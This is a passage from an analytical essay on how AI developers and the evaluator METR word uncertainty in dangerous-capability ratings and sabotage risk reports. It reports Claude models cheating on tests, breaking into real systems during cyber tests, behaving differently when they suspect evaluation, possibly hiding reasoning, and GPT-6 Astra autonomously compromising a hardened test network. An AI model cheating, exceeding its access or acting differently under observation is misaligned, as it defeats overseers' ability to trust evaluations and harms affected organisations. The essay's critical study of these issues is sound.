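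Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These comparisons with other models show that ability had risen, but not whether it had passed the threshold.

In its explanation, Anthropic did not name a result that would have settled the matter. It said that such tests are "inherently challenging" and take longer as models approach a threshold, and that it was still working on the answer. Its main claim was that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said it was deploying the model under "a higher standard than we are sure is needed", and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

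A company's decision to add stronger protections to a model is poor evidence that the model is dangerous if the company would also add them to a harmless one. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put such protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready and to practise using them.

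Anthropic did reach firmer conclusions about other cases in the same report, which makes the unsettled one easier to recognise.

| Model | Standard | Anthropic's judgement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | ASL-3 | "Sufficiently far below" the threshold | Ruled out |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-3 | "Did not approach" the thresholds of concern | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | "Could not rule out the need" | Unsettled |
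| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-4, the next level up | Not required | Ruled out |

### What an exam can rule out

"Could not rule out" means that the tests failed to exclude a dangerous capability. How worrying that is depends on the tests and on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

Suppose specialists think there is a 20% chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer gives the model a hard virology exam. Of the models that have this ability, 95% would pass. So would 60% of the models that lack it, because it is easier to know the facts than to talk a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. In a thousand such cases, the results would be:

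| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 190 | 10 |
| Lacks the ability | 480 | 320 |
| Share that has it | 28% | 3% |

If the model fails the exam, the developer can nearly rule the ability out. If it passes, the chance that it has the ability rises only from 20% to 28%. The developer could then truthfully write "we cannot rule it out", but that was also true before the exam. If the specialists had started at 2%, a pass would leave the chance at about 3%, and the developer would use the same words.

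A written exam is useful mainly while models fail it. Once every new model passes, the exam can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and passing is only weak evidence that a model has one. Stronger evidence requires a test closer to the feared event, such as a controlled study in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model, though even they have to work on a harmless substitute. Software is easier to test, because a developer can run an attack against a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it works.

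In its framework, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in July 2025, it wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. That wording leaves its confidence unclear, because a company without definitive evidence could have anything from a strong suspicion to almost none. An intelligence analyst would have had to state a level of confidence and give reasons for it.

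The following month OpenAI used nearly the same sentence about gpt-5-thinking, a version of its next main model. Readers couldn't tell from the two sentences alone whether the evidence had strengthened, weakened or stayed the same.

The rating also may not have reflected a jump in ability. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies' safety practices, read the system card for ChatGPT agent and found that the agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI may have become more cautious about similar scores, or it may have thought that the agent's new tools mattered in ways the tests missed.

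Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Google reported that the model may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for "Uplift Level 1", the level at which a model could significantly help people with few resources to develop such weapons. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, dangerous abilities are "critical capability levels", and an alert threshold is a test result that flags when a model *may* have reached one. Google's statement was therefore uncertain in two ways, because the model may have reached the alert threshold, and reaching it would mean only that the model may have the ability.

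The companies also differed in how certain they had to be before acting. Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher standard for any model that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so doubt alone was enough. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff formally decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, though work on safeguards begins earlier if a model "appears likely" to cross it. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore have made different decisions. Adding safeguards on inconclusive evidence can be sensible, since a larger possible loss justifies acting with less certainty, but the safeguards don't make the evidence any stronger.

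### How other people retold the decisions

Some coverage lost the distinction. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions", but OpenAI had said it had no definitive evidence that the model *could* help a novice cause severe harm. The article included a caveat but misstated it, saying there was no direct evidence that the model *had* enabled such harm. A reader would conclude that the danger was proven and that the only open question was whether the model had already contributed to harm.

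The Decoder wrote that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", and in the next sentence that it "may have reached" the alert threshold. The second sentence is accurate, but the first is misleading because Google uses "critical" for the level that the alert threshold is meant to warn of.

TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* contained a smaller error, which made Opus 4 sound safer. It said the model "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, though Anthropic had said only that it didn't know. The same sentence added that Anthropic could not rule out that it had, so the error did little harm.

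Other accounts preserved the uncertainty. In Fortune (2025), one OpenAI employee said "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice, and another, safety researcher Keren Gu, repeated that the company lacked definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk". In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said plainly, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

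Even these careful accounts tend to replace "capability" with "risk". Kaplan spoke of ruling out "the risk", and Fortune said that OpenAI had classed the model as "high risk". Companies have encouraged this. OpenAI defines High abilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which a journalist might understandably shorten to "high risk".

Including Semafor's headline about bioterror, there are now seven accounts of the 2025 decisions. Four of them made something uncertain sound more certain, at least in a headline or a phrase. Three made the danger sound more certain than the company had said, and TechRepublic made the model sound safer. The seven are not a random sample, so they show that the mistake happens but not how common it is.

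### Stein-Perlman's criticism

A developer can also be too quick to declare that a model lacks a capability. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman argued that evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models' capabilities were not too dangerous. His main complaint was that the companies published scores, often high ones, without explaining why those scores indicated safety.

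OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. The model did so well on one that the test was nearly useless, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices but couldn't yet, and it did not explain how it could tell. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help users through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of Sonnet 4 without saying what most of them meant or which ones its conclusion depended on. It often pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Such comparisons only rank the models, so they don't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, or that Opus 4 was dangerous because it beat Sonnet 3.7.

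The companies reported test results and a decision but left out the fourth of the five steps, which was to state what would change their minds. Stein-Perlman thought this would be easy to add.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies tested their models half-heartedly and so underestimated them. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic had measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why.

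Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of this kind and later about 0.72, having allowed the model several attempts. A simple pass-or-fail task shows how large this effect can be. If a model succeeds on 15% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

Both figures are correct. The 15% success rate for a single try suits a setting where one failure ends the attempt, and the eight-try rate suits an attacker who can keep trying and recognise success. A reader who sees only "15%" can't know that the model would succeed in nearly three out of four cases with eight tries.

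Stein-Perlman admitted that he picked striking examples because companies publish too little about their testing methods for outsiders to study them systematically. His examples are therefore good evidence that the reports left out essential reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models were more dangerous than the companies thought.

Readers' replies were mixed. One defended very demanding thresholds, arguing that the tests required neither long-term memory nor learning on the job, so a model could score well and still have little practical use. That is a decent argument against alarm over high test scores. But the same reader agreed that Anthropic should have been more open, and could not see why Opus 4 might be dangerous if Sonnet 4 was not. Another reported that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws, which suggested that the published cyber results were too low. A third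 asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

Some later reports supplied part of what he had asked for. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google described studying several serious cyber attacks, estimating the cost of each step with specialists, and asking how far AI could reduce those costs. It used the answers to interpret its test scores, which connects them to harm in a way that bare percentages don't. In biology, the three companies and xAI had all accepted by the end of August that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities, so their claims of safety now depended on safeguards.

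### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Cybersecurity provides the clearest example of a company replacing doubt with a demonstration. In December 2025, as Axios reported, OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cybersecurity ability, because its models' success rate in one hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion, it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra.

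SiliconANGLE reported that statement accurately but described OpenAI's levels as "a rating system for AI risks". The distinction between risk and capability mattered here because OpenAI could reduce the risk from Astra by restricting access, without making the model less capable.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

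Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it took control of a computer through a web page that the browser opened, and combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

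A working exploit is far better evidence than a high exam score, and it shows that the model can attack that particular system. Extending the claim to "many" systems still takes judgement. OpenAI's summary also softened the wording a little, from "without human intervention" in the definition to "without a person guiding each step". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, concluded that attackers could do real damage with the model, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may just have meant different things by "hardened". Until that is clear, a climate author would probably grade the evidence as strong and the agreement as less than high.

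### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested the second way of meeting the threshold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong defences. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it planted none. The models started on a computer with access to the network but had no login details. They had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research department's administrator. AISI gave them only this goal.

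Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. According to Constantin, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

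GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs against the same network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about once in twenty tries, so Astra's true success rate on this network is very probably higher than 78%. But because the runs tested only one network, they provide just one thoroughly tested example for a claim about well-protected targets in general.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits from AISI's technical report. No human or AI defenders responded to the attacks. AISI had turned off a Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they started from a better position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. Most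 of these limits made the attack easier, though AISI also noted that larger budgets, better tools or a human partner could have made the models more effective.

None of this measures how likely a serious attack is. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes in its abstract that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public versions. OpenAI reported that Astra, with its safeguards, refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get round them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also did not show harm as severe as the rating stands for. OpenAI associates Critical cyber ability with a possible catastrophe, such as an attack on military or industrial systems, which is far more serious than a stolen password hash in a fictional company.

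The rating didn't prevent a release either. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model. Reading "Critical" as "too dangerous to release" would therefore misrepresent both the model's ability and OpenAI's decision.

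### Do the companies' scales show how good the evidence is?

OpenAI's scale uses the same label, "High", whether the company has shown that a model has the ability or has only failed to rule it out. Only the text around the label distinguishes the two cases.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "treat this launch as High" | Precaution without definitive evidence |
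| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | "treat" it "as High" | The same |
| December 2025 | Future models | "as though each new model could reach 'high'" | A trend in scores |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | "cannot rule out" Critical | Preliminary tests and expert opinion |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | "meets" Critical | Working attacks on real software |

A careful reader can tell what state the evidence is in from the words "treat as" and "meets". Headlines and comparison tables usually include only "High" or "Critical". In a table, Astra's Critical rating would look like just a more extreme version of ChatGPT agent's High rating, even though it also rests on much better evidence.

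The framework's rules don't require OpenAI's advisory group to grade its confidence, so they provide no confidence label to report with the rating. The group reviews the test results and can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more research. It uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. For safeguards, the group can find that it is "confident" they are sufficient, but the rules don't set levels of confidence there either. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and its statements about Astra repeat the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI now also publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. In it, OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers should check which definition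 of severity a claim relies on.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protection until the company had shown that a model was well below the threshold. This is a good rule for deciding what to do when in doubt. But "ASL-3" named a set of safeguards, so the label was the same for a model that plainly needed them and for one, like Opus 4, that might not.

Google DeepMind comes closest to labelling its evidence, because it reports separately whether a model reached the alert threshold and whether it reached the critical capability level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' policies, Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the first but not the second for cyber attacks. Readers can see that Google decided the model lacked the dangerous capability despite the alert, but not how sure Google was. A model may reach the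 alert threshold because it is just short of the dangerous level, or because the tests are too crude to tell whether it has reached that level. In the first case Google should get its safeguards ready, and in the second it also needs a better test.

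## Checking a risk report: low risk and a weak case for low risk

A developer can be right that its models are safe without having shown it, so anyone checking a risk report should judge the stated level of risk separately from the support for it. Anthropic has published such reports since October 2025, and the independent evaluator METR has reviewed several of them. METR's reviewers score each main claim for the quality of its reasoning and for how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, then say whether they agree with the claim. More than once, they have accepted a conclusion while finding serious faults in the argument for it.

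### The 2025 pilot report

The pilot report concerned sabotage: harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord, such as planting a flaw in safety research, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". Their case relied on three general claims about the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains these scores:

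| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Non-critical issues | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issues | Mostly agree |
| Its contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | Non-critical issues | Agree |

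A "non-critical" issue is a significant flaw that, in METR's judgement, does not overturn the conclusion.

Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) also said it lacked "high confidence" that its tests had drawn out the model's full abilities in this area. These statements are all about the premises, while the summary gives the conclusion as a level of risk without stating any confidence in it.

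Moderate confidence in the premises can still support a very low risk if several things have to go wrong together. Suppose "moderately confident" means 80% for each premise, and that a model with both dangerous goals and the ability to hide them would cause a catastrophe one time in a hundred. If the two premises fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.04%

But the failures may be connected, because a model that is better at deception than its developer thinks could also hide its real goals during testing. If the two premises always failed together, the chance would be 0.2%, five times as high. Anthropic also went through nine possible routes to catastrophe one by one, rather than relying on the general claims alone.

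METR mainly disagreed about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad motives would have to plan its deception, and that the planning would show in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might learn to conceal a motive without writing anything down, especially if training had penalised it for suspicious reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR said the disagreement slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion, but it still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of this one.

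METR agrees in its executive summary that the risk is "low", but calls it "very low" in the body of the review. This inconsistency hardly mattered in 2025, but in 2026 Anthropic began to treat "low" and "very low" as different ratings.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the value of finding nothing

Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The company had looked for evidence of dangerous goals using simulated scenarios, monitoring and studies of the model's internal workings, and had found none. It also claimed that the model was "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from such an assessment.

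METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic had found no such evidence, but marked the claim about hiding as "Uncertain". Finding no evidence is reassuring only if the search would probably have found any that existed. The reviewers suspected that the model could recognise many of the scenarios as artificial. They also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not tested the two models under identical conditions. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but missing it suggested that the assessment could have missed other problems too. METR also complained that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals.

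Anthropic relied on the same alignment assessment later in its argument, when it claimed that the model posed little risk of poisoning the training data of future models, sabotaging government decisions or quietly underperforming on safety research. Because of these doubts about the assessment, METR only "mostly" agreed with each claim.

METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". That record, which came from outside the report, is strong evidence that the model does not often misbehave in conspicuous ways, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that would take months to show, such as a hidden flaw in code that a future model could exploit.

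People can also fail to notice an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan missed some transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, and in August the company identified a fourth case from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement about public use remains accurate, because this incident happened in a test before release. But it went unreported for about seven months, so a few weeks without a reported incident are weaker evidence than they seem.

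### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger that a model might automate research and development, in AI or another field, and so lead to a catastrophe. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer establish an upper limit on its ability. The company instead surveyed 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

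Three people first answered that this was likely, and two answered that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

However, one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a miscount. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and removed the objection from an updated version of its review.

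METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, lists further faults in the survey:

| Fault | Why it matters | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | People who thought 1% and 45% gave the same answer | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Earlier METR trials with programmers gave it reason to doubt such judgements | Significant |
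| Only 16 people took part | A small group can easily miss something | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied danger | They may have felt pressure to change their minds | Minor |
| The survey's introduction mentioned ruling out a higher safety level, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" | The wording may have prompted reassuring answers | Minor |

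The answer options were the most serious problem. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could still have written that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though 45% is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

METR had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic could have tested for pressure by also questioning some of the 11 people who had given reassuring answers, to see whether any switched to less reassuring ones.

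Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, reasoning that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate fields such as weapons research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence. It also pointed out that AI could be dangerous before it automates research completely. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, AI progress could speed up enormously.

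METR's scores show where it thought the argument failed:

| Step | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, or come very close | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Agree |

METR could accept the conclusion because it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Such automation among public users would be hard to hide for long. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and other information, which helped but was not conclusive. METR said that if it relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low.

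Much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Someone deciding in February whether to trust the report could not have known that the following months would be uneventful, so METR's later agreement doesn't show that the report had justified its conclusion at the time.

METR's ratings also have a weakness. METR calls a fault "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, so a worthless argument may not get the worst rating if other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of these faults critical. Readers who want to know how good an argument is need to read the objections as well as the ratings.

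### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's labels for the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) changed over the following months.

| Date | Model or report | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "very low", corrected from "low" |
| August 2026 | Risk Report on models up to mid-July | "low" |
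| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

In April Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not suffice for more capable models. The label remained "very low", so readers had to read the text to learn that both the risk and the doubts had grown. The June change only corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had said "low" where the detailed section said "very low".

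In August, Anthropic raised its stated level of risk because it had become less confident. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and allowed that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

This can be legitimate. The specialist in the earlier example divides her belief between a reassuring account of a danger (a 0.01% chance of disaster) and an alarming one (2%). If surprising news raises her belief in the alarming account from 1% to 10%, her average estimate rises from about 0.03% to 0.21%, although she still thinks the reassuring account is much more likely. But someone who sees only the new label can't tell whether Anthropic had learned that sabotage was more likely or had become less sure that it was unlikely. In the second case, a good study might bring the label back down.

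The same report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) by the security blog ai.rud.is. Weaker confidence therefore changed the label for misalignment but not the one for automated research. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the difference, but readers can't learn them from the labels. The blog also wrote that two of the four kinds of risk had "moved up in severity", although the stated reason for misalignment was uncertainty and the feared catastrophe had not become any worse.

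The wording of the individual claims also needs care. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) called it "very unlikely" that the company's models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. According to its four supporting claims, the company's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each made such misalignment "unlikely", while its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its review of the actual training each made it "somewhat unlikely".

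Several modest reasons can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds of misalignment, and each of the four reasons alone would reduce the chance to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Four independent reasons would give odds of 1 to 81, a chance of about 1.2%. But if all four rest on the assumption that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, a single mistake about that could undermine them all, and the right figure might be much closer to 25%. A reader therefore has reason to check what the supporting claims have in common.

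METR reviewed the research section of the August report with far more access to internal information than it had in the spring. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns ability. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The amount of checking behind a METR review can therefore vary considerably. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this second review, though it made no redactions.

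### Mythos 5.2 and the suspicion of being tested

In November 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 the same "low" rating. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports that the company's own investigations also found that the model was more aware of its situation than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that a model's ability to recognise tests affects how confident the company can be that the model is safe.

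Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to check whether a belief that it was being tested had influenced a substantive choice. Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of transcripts from automated audits of the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 audits of a model and sees no serious misbehaviour. All 1,000 results count as evidence if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But if it always behaves well when it suspects one, the audits in which it was suspicious are no evidence of how it acts when it isn't.

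| Audits in which the model is suspicious | Audits that still count | Highest failure rate a clean result leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 5.8% |

At any higher failure rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Discarding 43% of the audits does little harm. But if the developer has to discard 95% of them, the rest would miss a 3% failure rate about one time in five. The sensible adjustment depends on how suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

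A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, and the models broke into real systems. METR considered Opus 4.6's deceptive behaviour in a simulated business less worrying because the model sometimes indicated that it believed it was in a game.

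Because the model often suspects that it is being tested, its "low" rating deserves less confidence than the same rating would for a model that rarely did. The suspicion is not evidence that the model has dangerous aims. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by reporting how the rate of misbehaviour changes when it makes the same scenarios more or less realistic, or when it suppresses the internal signs of suspicion.

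METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it "unlikely". It stated its confidence and the likelihood together, whereas American intelligence analysts would have to put them in separate sentences.

### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers in fields such as aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A safety case usually ends with an unqualified claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers also state how much confidence such a claim deserves.

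A claim that an AI system poses low risk is like a forecast that tomorrow will be sunny. If past records show that such forecasts come true 19 times out of 20, that 95% measures how far to trust the forecast, separately from the weather it predicts. The reliability of AI risk claims is harder to judge because nobody has a long record of claims about catastrophe to check.

Barrett and colleagues used an existing method called Assurance 2.0. The developer first builds the positive argument, linking each piece of evidence to a claim by explicit steps. Reviewers, preferably including outsiders, then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt some part of it. Finally the developer records the doubts that remain and decides whether they are tolerable. METR's criticisms of the employee survey fit the scheme well:

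- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Two employees had first said that the model could already replace a junior researcher.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence, as METR did when it objected to the survey's leading wording.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration of research.

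The method also separates belief in a claim from what a particular piece of evidence adds to it. One measure of the weight of evidence E for a claim C is the change in probability it produces:

P(C | E) − P(C)

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure, before reading the February report, that Opus 4.6 can't automate a field of research. The report's survey raises this to 91%, and independent tests and months of public use then raise it to 99%. The survey contributed only one of the nine percentage points gained. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how METR could judge the claim very probably true and still find that the report did little to show it.

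Barrett and colleagues then tried to calculate how confident one could be in a small part of an argument that an AI system could not cause serious harm through new kinds of cyberattack. One step held that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of detecting such an attack. The supporting evidence included a successful test of the emergency procedure. A possible defeater was that staff would not follow the procedure under real pressure.

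This fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each, so reaching 95% requires a confidence p in each component such that

p⁷ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.993

Another method adds up the doubts. If a total doubt of 5% is split equally among seven components, each can have about 0.7%, which again means 99.3% confidence in each. With only 90% confidence in each component, multiplying the seven together would give 48%. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and 95% confidence would be far too low for a claim about a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in components that depend on judgements about the future.

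The odds are better if a developer has separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. This calculation doesn't apply to two arguments that rely on the same alignment assessment, because they aren't independent.

Experts in safety cases are sceptical of numerical confidence too. In an earlier study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed it negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a body of evidence to a single reliable figure. Even the developers of Assurance 2.0 say that the absolute numbers mean little, and recommend using them only to compare arguments or find the weakest component. Barrett and colleagues also had language models estimate the probabilities as a simulated panel of experts. Other people can repeat that procedure,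 but its estimates can still be wrong.

They recommend assessing confidence anyway, because looking for doubts improves the argument. This seems right, and a developer can do most of the assessment without giving a final percentage. Readers would learn more from a list of the components, with a grade and a reason for each, than from a bare "very low". The list would also partly address the complaint in Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute.

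### One conclusion with separate labels

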